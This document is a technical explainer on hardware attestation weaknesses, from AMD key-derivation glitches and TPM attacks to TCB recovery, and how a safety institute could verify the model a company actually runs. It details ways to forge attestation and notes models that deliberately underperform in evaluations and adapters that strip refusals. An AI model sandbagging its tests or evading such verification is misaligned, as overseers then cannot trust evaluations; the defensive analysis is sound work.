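The derivation has to run in one direction only, from newer versions to older ones, because a chip may still need its previous key for a while after an update. Repeated hashing achieves this. As a simplified example, take a chip with a fused secret *S* and a highest possible version of 4:

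- version 4 uses *S*
- version 3 uses *H*(*S*)
- version 2 uses *H*(*H*(*S*))

Here *H* is a hash function, which is easy to compute and impractical to reverse. Firmware at version 3 receives only *H*(*S*). It can hash that again to get the value for version 2, but it can't recover *S*.

Some code has to start with *S*, however, and in AMD's chips it is the code in the Secure Processor's read-only memory, which runs before any firmware. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021), Buhren, Hans Niklas Jacob, Thilo Krachenfels and Seifert briefly disturbed the processor's supply voltage to make this code accept their public key in place of AMD's, so it loaded firmware they had signed. They ran their own code on the Secure Processors of Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3 chips, extracted the endorsement secrets, and showed how to derive valid signing keys for any firmware version. An attacker who has these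 keys no longer needs physical access, because the keys work on any computer.

An update can't fix this, because AMD can't rewrite read-only memory in chips it has already sold, and the attacker can derive the keys for future versions in advance. A verifier that must guard against physical access has to reject every processor from the affected generations. The same weakness later exposed the secrets of AMD's firmware TPM.

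### AMD's microcode signatures

A flaw in how AMD processors check their microcode, CVE-2024-56161, has a better outcome for verifiers. Google's security researchers disclosed it in February 2025 and explained it a month later in *Zen and the Art of Microcode Hacking*. AMD signs each microcode update and includes the public key for checking the signature. To check that the key is AMD's, the processor computes a short fingerprint of it and compares this with a built-in value.

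AMD computed the fingerprint with AES-CMAC, which is designed to authenticate messages between parties who share a secret key. Anyone who knows that key can construct different data with the same fingerprint. AMD had put the same key into several generations of processors, and it was an example key printed in a public American standard. The researchers could therefore create their own public key that the processor accepted as AMD's, and sign any microcode they wanted. As a harmless demonstration, they made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4.

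The attack requires administrator rights on the host but no physical access, so the hostile hypervisor that SEV-SNP is designed to withstand could easily carry it out. Altered microcode can change how the main cores treat a confidential virtual machine while the Secure Processor keeps signing reports with a key that has not been stolen.

An update can restore trust here because the flaw did not expose the fused secrets. AMD fixed the faulty check in new microcode and released Secure Processor firmware, which some platforms need before their attestation reports can show the fix. The signing key depends on the microcode version, so a verifier can require a version that includes the fix. If the verifier sets the minimum too low, it will accept a server whose operator may have rewritten the processor's instructions.

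## Weaknesses in Trusted Platform Modules

Many computers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate chip or firmware emulating one, which stores keys and signs records of what the computer booted. A verifier who doubts a processor's own reports may use the TPM as a second source of evidence. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, defined the TPM in 2003, and Windows 11 requires version 2.0. Companies such as Infineon and STMicroelectronics make the separate chips, called discrete TPMs. Intel's firmware TPM runs on the management engine and AMD's on the Secure Processor, so an attacker who breaks either component can threaten that component's TPM.

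### A signed record of the boot

A TPM keeps its record in Platform Configuration Registers. Software cannot write a value of its choice into them. It can only send the TPM a measurement, and the TPM then computes

new = H(old || measurement)

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256 and || joins two values end to end. The registers start at zero when the computer does. Each program in the boot sequence hashes the next one and sends the hash to the TPM before starting it.

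A toy version shows how the chain works. Let the register hold two digits, and let H multiply the old value by 7, add the measurement and keep the last two digits. The firmware's measurement is 12, the boot loader's 30 and the kernel's 45:

- 7 · 0 + 12 = 12
- 7 · 12 + 30 = 114, which leaves 14
- 7 · 14 + 45 = 143, which leaves 43

If somebody alters the boot loader so that its measurement becomes 31, the register goes from 12 to 15, and then to 50 instead of 43. The altered loader could hide this by reporting a false measurement for the kernel. If it reported 38 instead of 45, the toy register would end at 43 again, because 7 · 15 + 38 = 143. With SHA-256, finding such a false measurement is infeasible in practice, and the loader cannot remove its own measurement, because the firmware sent it before the loader started.

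To prove the record to a remote verifier, the TPM signs a digest of the chosen registers together with the verifier's random number, as Gedela and Yaswanth (2026) explain in *TPM-Attest*. It signs with an attestation key that it never releases. The manufacturer gives each TPM a separate endorsement key and certifies that key. To link the two keys, a certificate authority encrypts a secret to the endorsement key and names the attestation key it is about to certify. The TPM decrypts the secret only if it also holds that attestation key, so the authority certifies the attestation key when the TPM returns the correct secret.

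Unlike a TEE, a TPM does not protect a program while it runs, because it neither encrypts the computer's memory nor keeps the hypervisor out. Linux can extend the TPM's record beyond the boot by hashing each program's file when the program starts, and Gedela and Yaswanth used this to protect a game they had written from cheating. Their system blocked four attacks, including a swapped game file, but as they had predicted, it missed two that changed the game's memory while it was running. The safety institute would face the same gap if it relied on a TPM alone, because the company's administrators could replace the tested model in memory after the TPM had signed an accurate record.

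### Weak primes in Infineon chips

Some TPMs failed at making keys. For an RSA key, Infineon's chips chose each of the two secret primes in the form

*p* = *k* · *M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*)

where *M* is a fixed product of small primes (2 · 3 · 5 · 7 and so on) and only *k* and *a* are random. A number of this form is never divisible by any of those small primes, which makes the search for a prime faster. It also makes the result far more predictable. With *M* = 2 · 3 · 5 · 7 = 210, an ordinary large prime can leave 48 different remainders after division by *M*, but one of Infineon's can leave only 12.

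For 2,048-bit keys, *M* is so large that anyone who knows *a* knows all but roughly 50 of the 1,024 bits of *p*. In 2017, Matus Nemec and colleagues published ROCA ("Return of Coppersmith's Attack"), which guesses *a* and finds the rest of *p* with a technique due to Don Coppersmith. The technique needs only about half the bits of *p*, so they could replace *M* with one of its divisors, leaving far fewer values of *a* to try. They estimated that the attack would take at worst under 100 years on one processor core for a 2,048-bit key, and under three months for a 1,024-bit key. The work divides easily among machines, so a thousand cores would finish the longer key in about five weeks.

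As Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (2019) note in *TPM-FAIL*, the attacker needs only the public key and never has to touch the computer. If the TPM made its attestation key this way, the attacker can sign false records in its name, and if it made a disk-encryption key this way, the attacker can unlock the disk. Corrected firmware does not repair existing keys, so the owner has to replace them.

### Signing times that reveal the key

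Moghimi and colleagues also used the name TPM-FAIL for their own attack on elliptic-curve signatures. They found that some TPMs signed faster when the secret one-time number used in the signature began with zeros. As in CacheQuote, an attacker who collects enough signatures made with these short numbers can compute the private key.

Intel's firmware TPM processed the secret number used in each signature four bits at a time and skipped any leading groups of zeros, so its signing times fell into separate clusters. One number in 16 begins with four zero bits. The researchers needed 78 signatures made with such numbers for a 92% chance of finding the key, which meant timing 78 · 16 = 1,248 signatures. This took less than four minutes on a desktop computer where they had administrator rights. They also recovered the key of a VPN server, which lets remote users join a private network, by timing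 45,000 logins over a local network.

The other vulnerable TPM was a discrete chip from STMicroelectronics, whose key could be recovered after fewer than 40,000 signatures. It had a Common Criteria certificate at level EAL 4+, under rules that require protection against timing attacks, so the certificate is weak evidence that a chip is free of such leaks. In the same tests, Nuvoton's chip took the same time for every number, while Infineon's timing varied but with no apparent way to exploit it.

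TPM-FAIL lets an attacker forge attestation by recovering a TPM's signing key from the time it takes to sign. The timing leak appeared even in the command that signs the boot registers when the Intel TPM used a related signature scheme, and 1,040 of those signatures were enough to recover the key. Intel released new firmware in November 2019, and STMicroelectronics supplied a corrected chip that resisted the attack. A verifier would still need a new attestation key from every machine that had run the old firmware, because an operator who had recovered the old key before the update would keep it.

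### Reading everything AMD's firmware TPM holds

AMD's firmware TPM stores its keys and settings on the motherboard's flash chip, encrypted under keys that the Secure Processor derives from a secret unique to the chip. The faulTPM attack, published in 2023, used the voltage glitch from *One Glitch to Rule Them All* to run its own code on the Secure Processors of Zen 2 and Zen 3 desktop and laptop chips and extract the data needed to derive those keys. The equipment cost less than $200. With practice, the researchers could attack an unfamiliar computer in two to three hours. After that, they could see the TPM's current contents just by reading the flash chip again.

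The researchers demonstrated the attack on BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows. By default, the TPM releases BitLocker's disk key without user input, so they could decrypt the disk. Where the owner had also set a PIN, the disk's security depended on the strength of the PIN, because the researchers could try guesses on a fast computer without the TPM limiting the rate.

The consequences for attestation are worse, although the researchers did not demonstrate a forged record. The attack exposes the TPM's complete internal state, including its private keys, so the thief can sign any register values on any computer. According to Neowin's *faulTPM*, AMD replied that its processors' protections typically do not cover physical attacks and that it was working on hardware defences for future products. As with the endorsement keys, AMD cannot fix this in chips it has already sold.

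### Mistakes copied from shared code

Manufacturers build on reference source code that the Trusted Computing Group publishes for TPMs, so one mistake can appear in many brands. In 2023, the French security firm Quarkslab reported two flaws in this code, which let a malformed command make a TPM read or write two bytes past the end of the command. The read reveals very little. The write could crash the TPM or, at worst, let an attacker run code inside it and reach its keys, which would allow the attacker to forge attestations and unlock disks. How far an attacker could get depended on how each product arranged its memory.

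AMD published two more flaws in August 2026. According to TechSpot's *AMD's TPM implementation includes two high-severity flaws* (2026), Intel's researchers had reported that the reference code could read data out of bounds, and AMD found that this affected its firmware TPM. CVE-2026-6726 can leak information that lets an attacker recover credentials a certificate authority meant for the TPM. CVE-2026-6727 leaks RSA decryptions through their timing. TechSpot reports that an attacker might use either flaw to falsify attestation keys.

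A TPM's endorsement key is normally an RSA decryption key. To certify an attestation key, the authority encrypts a secret to the endorsement key and relies on the TPM to decrypt it only if the TPM holds that attestation key. An attacker who gets the secret some other way can obtain a certificate for an attestation key he made himself and keeps in an ordinary file, without stealing the TPM's real one.

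Both flaws require privileged access to the computer, which limits the danger from outsiders but not from an operator. AMD lists Ryzen processors from the 3000 to the 9000 series, Threadripper workstations and the small Epyc 4004 and 4005 servers as affected. Corrected firmware for most of them had been available since May. Updating does not cancel certificates that an authority issued earlier, so a careful verifier would ask each machine to certify a new attestation key after the update.

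### Tapping the wires

A discrete TPM sends data to the processor over wires on the motherboard. When BitLocker uses the TPM without a PIN, the disk key travels over those wires every time the computer starts. According to SCRT's *Privilege escalation through TPM Sniffing when BitLocker PIN is enabled* (2024), the connection is unencrypted and slow, so anyone with physical access to the computer can capture the key with inexpensive equipment. The logic analyser in NVISO's *Wake up and smell the BitLocker keys* (2024) cost around €300.

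In 2026 HP announced TPM Guard, a defence it developed with AMD and Intel and planned to deliver as a firmware update in July. According to ITPro's *It's not a good look for the PC ecosystem as a whole*, an attacker with a cheap tool can now tap the wires in less than a minute. HP's business computers could already detect someone removing the back cover and wipe themselves, but a training session at the Black Hat security conference taught participants to disable the sensor. HP is also working with the Trusted Computing Group on a common standard, which Ian Pratt of HP expected to take a couple of years to roll out.

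Tapping unlocks a disk but does not forge attestation, because the attestation key never crosses the wires. Only its signatures do.

An attacker who interferes with the connection can do more than one who only listens. Moghimi and colleagues cite earlier attacks that tampered with the registers by short-circuiting pins on the bus. If a discrete TPM resets while the computer keeps running, its registers return to their starting values, and an attacker who controls the computer can then send the measurements of an approved system one after another. In the toy example, the attacker would send 12, 30 and 45, and the register would read 43 whatever was running. The TPM would then sign this false record with its genuine key. Encrypting the traffic would not by itself prevent such a reset.

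### Turning back the PIN counter

Firmware TPMs communicate with the processor inside the chip package, so an attacker cannot read their traffic by tapping an external bus. But they store their state on the external flash chip, so an attacker can copy the encrypted data and write it back later. The old copy still passes the integrity check, as stale memory does in DDRop.

The stored state includes the number of wrong PIN guesses. Windows configures the TPM to lock after 32 failures and then, according to Microsoft's documentation, to allow one more guess every ten minutes. If an attacker restores an old copy of the state, the count returns to its earlier value. Some flash chips guard against this with counters that are only supposed to go up. The processor increases the counter when it saves new state, and at the next start it rejects state that doesn't match the counter.

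In *Hello Again*, Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026) tested nine computers and found several ways around this protection. Flash chips from Winbond, which has more than a quarter of the market, leaked the key that authenticates their counter messages when the researchers briefly lowered the supply voltage. With that key, an interposer between the flash chip and the processor can report any count the attacker wants. AMD's processors tell the flash chip to increase the counter but never check that it did, so an interposer only has to block the command, whichever company made the flash chip. Two AMD desktops, one Zen 2 and one Zen 5, had no such counters and accepted an old copy without any interposer. Three Intel machines without the counters rejected the old copy, apparently because Intel has a separate timer-based check.

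On an HP laptop with an AMD processor, the researchers tried 236 PINs in 57 minutes, or 4.14 a minute. At that rate, trying all 10,000 four-digit PINs would take 40 hours, compared with 69 days at one guess every ten minutes. On an Intel laptop with a Winbond chip, the longest time needed to guess a six-digit BitLocker PIN fell from 19 years to 20 days.

AMD could release a firmware update that makes its processors check the counter, but it had not committed to one when Werling and colleagues published in November 2026. Winbond was considering a redesigned chip. Microsoft said it would raise its recommended minimum for Windows PINs to six digits, which would lengthen the 40-hour attack to 168 days.

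These attacks unlock computers and do not forge attestation. Old state contains no readable private key, and it excludes the boot registers, which the TPM rebuilds at every start. Someone who finds the PIN can use the computer's login keys, but only on that computer. There is one indirect risk for a verifier. If it relied on a count stored in the TPM, for instance to check that a server had not gone back to older software, the operator of an affected machine could restore the earlier count.

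### A virtual TPM that relies on the TDX quote

A virtual machine in a cloud has no TPM chip of its own, so the provider supplies a virtual TPM, a program that accepts the same commands. Moghimi and colleagues point out that this program ordinarily runs within the hypervisor's trust boundary. Its signatures then give no assurance beyond the provider's own. For confidential virtual machines, Microsoft's Azure instead runs the virtual TPM under TDX protection, and the TDX quote authenticates the virtual TPM's attestation key.

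BuilderNet, the Ethereum service on which Chuang and colleagues tested the PCK they had extracted in TEE.fail, used this Azure evidence. The virtual TPM evidence had its own key and its own record of the boot, but it was not an independent check on the machine, because only the TDX quote showed that the key belonged to a real virtual TPM. An attacker with a stolen PCK could therefore forge both pieces of evidence by generating a key pair, writing a TDX quote that certified it, and signing whatever register values BuilderNet expected.

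Some schemes for proving a server's location use a physical TPM certified by a manufacturer other than Intel, because it does not depend on Intel's keys. An outsider with a stolen PCK would then have to break the TPM too. The company in the institute's example would have an easier task because it owns the server and could reset the TPM's registers without extracting its keys.

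## Updates and revocation after a key leaks

A stolen attestation key keeps producing valid signatures until verifiers stop accepting it. To make them stop, Intel can use TCB recovery, which moves patched machines to new keys and marks the old ones out of date. It can also revoke a single key without affecting other machines.

### TCB recovery step by step

Suppose a processor's microcode has security version 7, and researchers report a flaw that leaks attestation keys.

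1. Intel writes new microcode that closes the leak and has version 8.
2. The owner of each server installs it. Often this means updating the motherboard's firmware and restarting. For some flaws, according to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, the operating system can load the microcode, shut down all enclaves and raise the security version without a restart.
3. The higher version gives the machine a new PCK and a new attestation key, which a thief can't compute from the old ones.
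4. Intel issues a certificate for the new PCK, which the operator has to download.
5. Intel publishes a signed list of the versions that count as up to date for each type of processor. Version 7 is no longer among them.
6. Each verifier decides whether to refuse machines at version 7.

None of these steps disables the stolen key or its certificate. All the protection comes from step 6, which a verifier can't take until it has the new list.

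Intel makes each list available on the day it discloses the flaw, but only to verifiers that ask for "early" data. Verifiers that ask for "standard" data, or don't specify, get it 12 months later. For recovery number 21, which fixed flaws in TDX, the two dates are 10 February 2026 and 10 February 2027. Until the second date, a verifier with default settings will treat a server that has only the earlier fixes as up to date. Intel carried out five recoveries between February 2024 and February 2026, never more than about eight months apart. At that pace, a year-old list always leaves out at least one published flaw.

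The delay is deliberate because, as Intel explains, a service might have to turn away a large share of its users if machines that nobody had updated yet became "out of date" at once. In *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, Intel moderator Scott_R_Intel announced that a verifier can request the list from any recovery between the standard and early ones. A verifier can also keep the previous list after a new one appears, typically for up to 30 days.

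The early list can be too strict. After recovery 19 in May 2025, Intel mistakenly required a firmware update on some processors where loading microcode from the operating system should have been enough. Scott_R_Intel wrote in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update* that Intel planned to correct the first of the affected list entries on 8 August. For almost three months, a verifier using the early list would have given a lower rating to some servers that had the fix.

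The safety institute should still use the early list, with a grace period of a few weeks. Intel's argument about turning away users makes sense for a consumer product, but a company that runs its own data centres can update its servers promptly. If it took several months, the institute would have to wonder whether the company was keeping old microcode on purpose.

### Revoking one key

Intel publishes signed lists of revoked certificates, and its verification library checks them. Adding a PCK certificate to a list is simple, but Intel has to know which key leaked. Researchers report the keys they extract, while a thief has good reason not to.

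The platform identifier in a PCK certificate offers one clue that a key has leaked, since it might appear in two places at once or after the owner has scrapped the server. Someone would have to compare records from many verifiers to notice.

Revocation was also slow under EPID, because every signer had to prove that it was not one of the revoked members. *SoK: SGX.Fail*, by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, calculated that if an attacker extracted and published the keys of about 720,000 machines in one group, each attestation by an honest member of that group would take about an hour. The attack would cost an estimated $36 million, or $50 per machine.

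### How long vulnerable machines stayed trusted

SGX.Fail also measured how quickly fixes reach machines. The researchers downloaded every firmware update they could find from six manufacturers of computers and motherboards, and searched them for the microcode that fixed six SGX flaws. They found about 5,300 cases in which an update was the first to fix one of these flaws on a particular product.

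HP released updates fastest, a median of 25 days after public disclosure, and Lenovo slowest, at 125 days. The median manufacturer took 52 days. Software makers do much better, and the researchers cite an earlier study in which 78.8% of software flaws had a fix by the time they became public. AMD's microcode took a median of 98 days to reach manufacturers' updates and Intel's took 61, counting updates of every kind.

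These figures are optimistic because they exclude products that never received a fix and measure when owners could have installed an update rather than when they installed it. Most people never update their motherboard's firmware, which has to be done manually and can damage the machine if it goes wrong.

Intel's own schedule added a longer delay. Intel did not change its attestation result for machines vulnerable to AEPIC Leak, a flaw that exposed stale data through the interrupt controller, until months after the attack's source code was public.

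| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 December 2021 | Researchers report AEPIC Leak to Intel |
| 9 August 2022 | AEPIC Leak becomes public |
| 1 October 2022 | The SGX.Fail researchers confirm that it works against the Secret Network and notify the network's developers |
| 4 October 2022 | The Secret Network stops accepting new machines |
| 29 November 2022 | Intel carries out TCB recovery for some platforms |
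| January 2023 | Date Intel set for some popular servers and desktops |

Intel originally planned the recovery for no later than 7 March 2023, 210 days after disclosure, but brought it forward after hearing from the researchers. Even so, the first machines kept their trusted status for 112 days. During that time, a verifier that accepted only fully trusted machines, as Intel advises strict callers to do, still accepted vulnerable ones.

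### The Secret Network

This delay exposed the Secret Network, the blockchain whose validating machines all share one master key. Its documentation had led users to think AEPIC Leak didn't affect them, because the network required a server feature that none of the processors in the original AEPIC work supported. Van Schaik and colleagues found a processor with both the feature and the flaw, and bought an HPE server that used it.

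Joining the network as an ordinary node required only a successful attestation, although proposing blocks required a deposit of about $35,000. Intel's service approved the researchers' server, and the network sent the master key to the server's enclave. The researchers then used AEPIC Leak to recover the enclave's sealing key and decrypted its stored copy of the master key. They extracted the server's EPID attestation key in the same way.

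To avoid harming anyone, the researchers decrypted only their own transactions and a private digital artwork they had made for the test, but the master key would have decrypted everything else too. The network had used the same key since it launched private contracts in September 2020, so a thief could have reconstructed users' balances and transfers since then.

According to *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, anyone who registered a vulnerable machine before the registration freeze on 4 October had a sealed copy of the master key on disk and could extract it at any time, without contacting the network again. Registration took no expertise, so some honest operators may have ended up with such a copy by accident and could decide to open it years later. The network's developers estimated that 4% of the nodes registered before the freeze were potentially vulnerable. That estimate leaves out attackers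 who used a non-vulnerable node they already ran to pass the master key to a vulnerable machine, which left no record on the blockchain.

TCB recovery could not undo this, because it gives a machine new keys but does not protect secrets that others sent to the machine while it was trusted. The network planned to move to a new master key, which protects later transactions, but anyone with the old key can still read earlier ones. Van Schaik and colleagues recommend that services refuse affected machines as soon as a flaw becomes public, without waiting for Intel's verdict, and decide in advance how to replace the secrets those machines already hold.

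### PowerDVD

PowerDVD, made by CyberLink, was the only software licensed to play ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on PCs. It used SGX to keep the disc keys away from the PC's owner. Unlike the Secret Network, CyberLink had a correct verdict from Intel, but it chose to accept machines that Intel had marked out of date, presumably because many customers would never update their firmware and would have been unable to play their discs.

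The researchers therefore used an unpatched Skylake laptop processor and extracted its attestation key with Foreshadow, an attack that had been public since 2018. They removed CyberLink's key-downloading program from its enclave, ran it as an ordinary program and signed a false quote for it. CyberLink's server sent it the disc keys. The researchers used these keys to play an unmodified disc in VLC, a free media player, on a Linux machine without SGX.

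The researchers expected CyberLink to keep accepting outdated machines. The same could happen with any verifier that also sells something to the people it verifies, since it loses a customer with each refusal. The institute doesn't have that problem, but it may face a different pressure if refusing a server means accusing a large company of cheating.

### Which leaks recovery can repair

TCB recovery works against leaks through software, such as Foreshadow or AEPIC Leak, once verifiers enforce it. The thief can decline the update on his own machine, but then he has only a version 7 key. The remaining danger comes from the time between disclosure and enforcement, and from whatever the thief learned before the fix.

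Intel has no fix for a leak from the memory bus, however, so it has no new version number to issue and the tapped server remains UpToDate. An update for an unrelated flaw may still replace the PCK, which would help against a technician who tapped the server once and no longer has access to it. But the server's owner can fit the interposer again after the update and extract the new key.

Some recoveries don't replace the PCK. Intel matches a PCK certificate to the versions of the processor's own components and of the Provisioning Certification Enclave. Recovery 21 instead updated the TDX module, the firmware that manages confidential virtual machines. A PCK stolen in late 2025 from a fully patched server should therefore have remained valid after February 2026, and the thief could write the new module's version into a forged quote.

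An update does not stop an attacker who has the decrypted root keys from a processor's fuses, because the attacker can derive each new PCK. If Intel knew which chip was compromised, it could revoke that chip. Otherwise, verifiers have to reject the whole processor family, which would be far more disruptive for a current Xeon than for Gemini Lake.

### Keys stolen before a machine is installed

Someone could extract the PCK from a processor months or years before it is installed, for example before selling it second-hand, and use the key once the machine is in service. Elod raised this problem on Intel's community forum after TEE.fail, in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK key?* The post asked what recovery procedures Intel supports, how long they take, and whether they could be combined with a physical audit and a locked enclosure to make sure nobody had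 already taken the key. As of November 2025 the question had no reply.

Intel's documents suggest a partial remedy. A PCK read from memory traffic belongs to the security version the machine had at the time, and nobody could have extracted a key for microcode that Intel had not yet released. A new owner can therefore physically secure the machine, wait for the next update that raises the processor's security version, and install it. A verifier that refuses older versions from that machine will then reject the stolen key.

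On Xeon Scalable servers, it may be quicker for the owner to wipe the flash memory that holds the shared platform keys and register the server with Intel again, which should give it a new PCK. Re-registering doesn't cancel the old certificate, so a verifier that accepts any genuine Intel machine would still be vulnerable to the stolen key. The verifier needs to record the new platform identifier and accept only that one. Neither method helps if the previous owner obtained the secrets in the fuses.

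Keys extracted earlier could defeat the institute's checks even if it gets every safeguard it asks for. Suppose the company agrees in 2027 to put its servers in a room that an independent inspector locks and monitors, so that nobody can fit an interposer. If the company bought the servers in 2025, it had two years to extract their PCKs. It could leave the locked servers untouched and answer the institute's challenges with quotes forged elsewhere, and the inspector would find nothing wrong. The institute should ask for new keys to be created after the room is locked, with the inspector present.

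### Secure Boot's forgotten loaders

Secure Boot, which lets a PC's firmware run only approved programs at startup, shows how long an old approval can remain valid when nobody is looking for it. Microsoft signs programs that the firmware may load. Linux distributions change their boot programs often, so Microsoft signs a small loader called a shim for each distribution, and the shim then checks the other boot programs.

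In February 2026 the security company ESET reported eleven old shims that let attackers bypass Secure Boot on most PCs, whatever operating system they ran. An attacker could add one of these shims to a PC that didn't already have it, and the firmware would accept its Microsoft signature. At least one shim dated from 2013, according to a press report quoted in *Long-Lived Vulnerability in Microsoft Secure Boot* (Schneier, 2026). The shim project had fixed one of the flaws about ten years earlier, but Microsoft had not revoked the signed copies that still contained it. Microsoft revoked all eleven shims on 9 June 2026, almost four months after ESET's report.

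The Microsoft certificate behind these signatures expired on 27 June, but Secure Boot ignores the expiry date when it checks a program. Programs that Microsoft validly signed with that certificate stay trusted until they are revoked or the PC's owner removes the certificate. A verifier of attestation reports can make a similar mistake if it ignores the expiry date of Intel's supporting data.

Microsoft's records are also incomplete. A public archive covers shims submitted since 2017, but Help Net Security's *No one knows how many old shims can still bypass UEFI Secure Boot* notes that no comparable record exists for earlier ones. Nobody can revoke a forgotten shim, just as Intel can't revoke a PCK it doesn't know was stolen.

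Listing each bad program also uses up space. PCs typically have 32 kB for the list of forbidden programs, and the response to a single 2020 flaw, BootHole, took 10 kB. Linux developers and Microsoft have since added minimum version numbers, which can exclude every older release at once, much as Intel's security versions do. But on Linux, the shim enforces the minimum, and shims built before the rule existed ignore it. Remote attestation avoids that weakness because the verifier applies the minimum on its own computer, where the operator of an old machine can't skip the check.

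## What attestation of a running AI model covers

If every key in the chain is safe and the company's server has all current updates, the institute can learn a good deal about the model answering its questions from a valid report, though less than it might assume.

### From launch to the first answer

The company's server has an Intel processor and eight Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs), which do almost all of a large model's arithmetic. The hypervisor launches a confidential virtual machine, and the TDX module hashes the machine's initial memory to produce the launch measurement. The machine then loads more software. TDX provides runtime measurement registers for this stage, and they work like a TPM's. Linux can use them to record the hashes of files the machine opens, according to a policy, as Imamura (2026) explains in *Attestable Audit*.

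TDX protects the processor and its memory, but a GPU needs unencrypted data in its own memory, and everything sent to it crosses a connection that the company can tap. Nvidia's confidential computing mode extends the protection to the GPU. Nvidia publishes few details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced the process together from driver code, patents and experiments on an H100 GPU:

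1. Nvidia burns a unique identity key into each GPU's fuses and certifies it.
2. At startup the GPU derives an attestation key from a fused secret and the hashes of its firmware, and certifies this key with the identity key.
3. The driver inside the virtual machine agrees on a shared secret with the GPU. Both derive from it the keys that protect the traffic between them.
4. Software in the virtual machine checks the GPU's certificates against its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate and asks an Nvidia service whether any of them has been revoked.
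5. The GPU signs a report containing hashes of its firmware and settings. The software compares these with the reference values Nvidia publishes for that driver and firmware.
6. If everything matches, the software can mark the GPU as ready for work.

Steps 4 to 6 happen inside the virtual machine, where the institute can't see them. Unless the institute asks for the GPU reports and checks them itself, it knows the checks took place only because it has read the code that performs them and found that code's hash in the measurements.

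The same is true of the weights, which the machine loads after launch. The model server computes their hash and records it in a runtime register or in the report's 64 free bytes. Imamura describes this arrangement for a server with open-source code and secret weights. The processor signs whatever hash the server supplies without examining the weights, so a dishonest server could supply the hash of the tested weights while loading others. The institute therefore has to inspect the server's code, compute its measurement and check that the report contains the same value.

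If the server hashes the model file on disk and then reads it again to load the model, the company can swap the file between the two reads. The server should instead copy the file into protected memory first and hash that copy.

To tie the weights and the GPUs to the institute's connection, the server can fill the free bytes with

H(random number, server's public key, hash of the weights, GPU reports)

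where H is a hash function with 64 bytes of output and the random number is the institute's challenge. The server sends the other inputs along with the quote so that the institute can recompute the hash.

| Fact | Evidence | What the institute relies on, besides Intel's keys |
|---|---|---|
| The machine started from known software | Launch measurement | The TDX module |
| It later loaded only expected programs | Hashes in runtime registers | The measured operating system |
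| The GPUs are genuine and run approved firmware | GPU reports | Nvidia, and the measured software if it made the check |
| The weights have the expected hash | Hash in a register or the free bytes | The measured model server |
| The connection ends inside the machine | Hash of the server's public key in the free bytes | The measured model server |

### What can change after launch

The runtime registers cover part of what the launch measurement misses. They would record an intruder's new program file if the Linux policy covers it, but they would not record a change to a program already in memory or an attack such as StackWarp.

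Control-flow attestation also records the order in which a program executes its parts. In *TrustMee*, Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) built a verifier component that replays this record against a map of the program's permitted paths. This can expose an intruder who diverts the program. It would not expose someone who changed the weights in memory, because the server would perform the same steps on different numbers.

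The connection to the GPU also has gaps. Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypted the contents of its commands to the GPU but left the commands' bookkeeping data readable in shared memory. A hostile host could alter this data to reorder, repeat or drop commands, which they describe as a possible partial loss of integrity. They also scanned the 4.2 million register locations through which a host can normally inspect an H100. Confidential mode hid nearly all of them, but 1,042 still returned values whose purpose Nvidia hasn't documented. They could not examine how Nvidia's closed CUDA software, which runs programs on the GPU, protects its own transfers. They did not show that a model's answers could be forged, but outsiders have had little opportunity to look for a way to do it.

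### The same weights, a different system

A matching hash shows the institute which weights the server loaded. If the institute has tested those weights, it can apply the results to the running model, but the match does not improve the tests themselves. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) mentions models that deliberately underperform during evaluations. Such a model would have the same hash during testing and in service, so a match would not reveal the underperformance.

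A model's answers also depend on more than its weights. The company might give the model a system prompt, standing instructions that precede each user's text. It might load an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the main ones, and so remove the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests without changing the hash of the original weights. Sampling settings control how random the choice of each word is. The server might also consult documents or call other programs, which may run outside the protected machine.

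The measured server can hash its adapters, system prompt and settings along with the weights and refuse to load anything else. Documents and tool results are harder to cover because they change between requests, so the institute has no fixed value to compare them with. At most, the server could sign a record of what it received for each answer.

Some confidential virtual machines run software in containers, which package a program with the files it needs. A policy determines which containers may start. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues note that Trustee, a widely used open-source verifier, reports only the hash of this policy. Their component instead lists the containers and commands that the policy permits, along with its debug settings. A verifier that accepts the hash without reading the policy could approve a machine whose operator is allowed to run their own commands.

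### Models spread across several machines

The largest models don't fit on a single server. If the company splits a model across 16 servers like the one above, the institute needs evidence about 16 processors and 128 GPUs. Each server holds a slice of the weights, so the institute also needs the hash of each slice. Whoever controls even one unprotected server could read the data passing through it and change the results it sends on. The institute normally connects only to the first server, so that server's measured software has to check the other 15.

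Confidential computing also makes such a system harder to build. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes machines in which eight GPUs exchange encrypted data directly. Between machines, Nvidia's confidential mode blocks direct transfers from GPU memory to the network card, so data has to pass through the processors of both machines. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how this detour affects performance. A new standard for attaching devices to confidential virtual machines could remove the detour, but the hardware and driver support was not yet available on their system.

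### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Even a perfect attestation report about one server does not show where the company sends its other customers' requests. Those customers get the same assurance only if their own software checks the servers they use. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute, which has handled Apple users' more demanding AI requests since 2024, to work this way.

Apple publishes the software images for Private Cloud Compute and records each release in a log designed so that nobody can alter or remove an entry undetected. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), Apple promised that devices would send data only to servers that can attest to running publicly listed software. The device encrypts the key to each request so that only servers whose measurements match a listed release can read it, according to a copy of the announcement on ComputerBase. Apple's *Security research on Private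 Cloud Compute* describes tools that let outsiders check the log's consistency, download a release and run it on their own Macs.

Apple also tries to limit what can happen after launch. *Private Cloud Compute* rules out privileged interfaces that would let Apple staff bypass the privacy protections, even during a serious outage, and bars the service from loading software at runtime that would expand anyone's access.

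The original service ran only on Apple's own chips in its own data centres. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security firm's assessment, notes that attestation gives users only limited guarantees there because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. The protection it offers against intruders and rogue employees therefore depends on trusting Apple, since users have no independent party to rely on.

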